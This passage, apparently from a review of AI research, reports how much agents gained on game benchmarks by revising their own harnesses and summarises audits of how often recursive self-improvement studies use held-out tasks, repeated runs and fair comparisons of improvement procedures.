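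These gains are too consistent across the 25 games to be luck. With Opus, revising the harness helped in 19 games and hurt in 4, and with Terra it helped in 18 and hurt in 6. The agents wrote useful tools, such as one that compares successive images of the game. On five longer games from EdgeBench, another benchmark, the gains were smaller: 6.4 points for Opus and 3.9 for GPT-5.4. On both benchmarks, the agents revised the harness for the game they were playing, so the results don't show that the revised harness would help in a different game.

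### How many studies repeat their runs

Hu and Tang cite Arce's (2026) audit of 41 papers, which found that studies commonly left out controls needed to support their conclusions. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen and colleagues counted such controls in 90 papers that described their own system in terms of recursive self-improvement and tested it. The search covered papers up to October 2026.

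| Evidence reported | All 90 studies | Random sample checked by people |
|---|---|---|
| Test on tasks that played no part in selection | 60% | 45% |
| Two or more complete runs with outside tests | 22% | 14% |

The figures from the random sample are more reliable, although they come from fewer than 30 studies. A language model did the first round of coding for the full set. Where its codes differed from the human coder's on the sample, a third reader sided with the human in 174 of 177 cases.

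Even several complete runs can't show that a system has become better at improving itself. Suppose an agent gains 10 points in its first round and 80 in a later one. It may have become better at finding improvements, or it may have reached a version that is easier to improve. To tell which happened, researchers have to compare the earlier and later improvement procedures using the same starting version and budget. Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improvement procedure, only four made this comparison.
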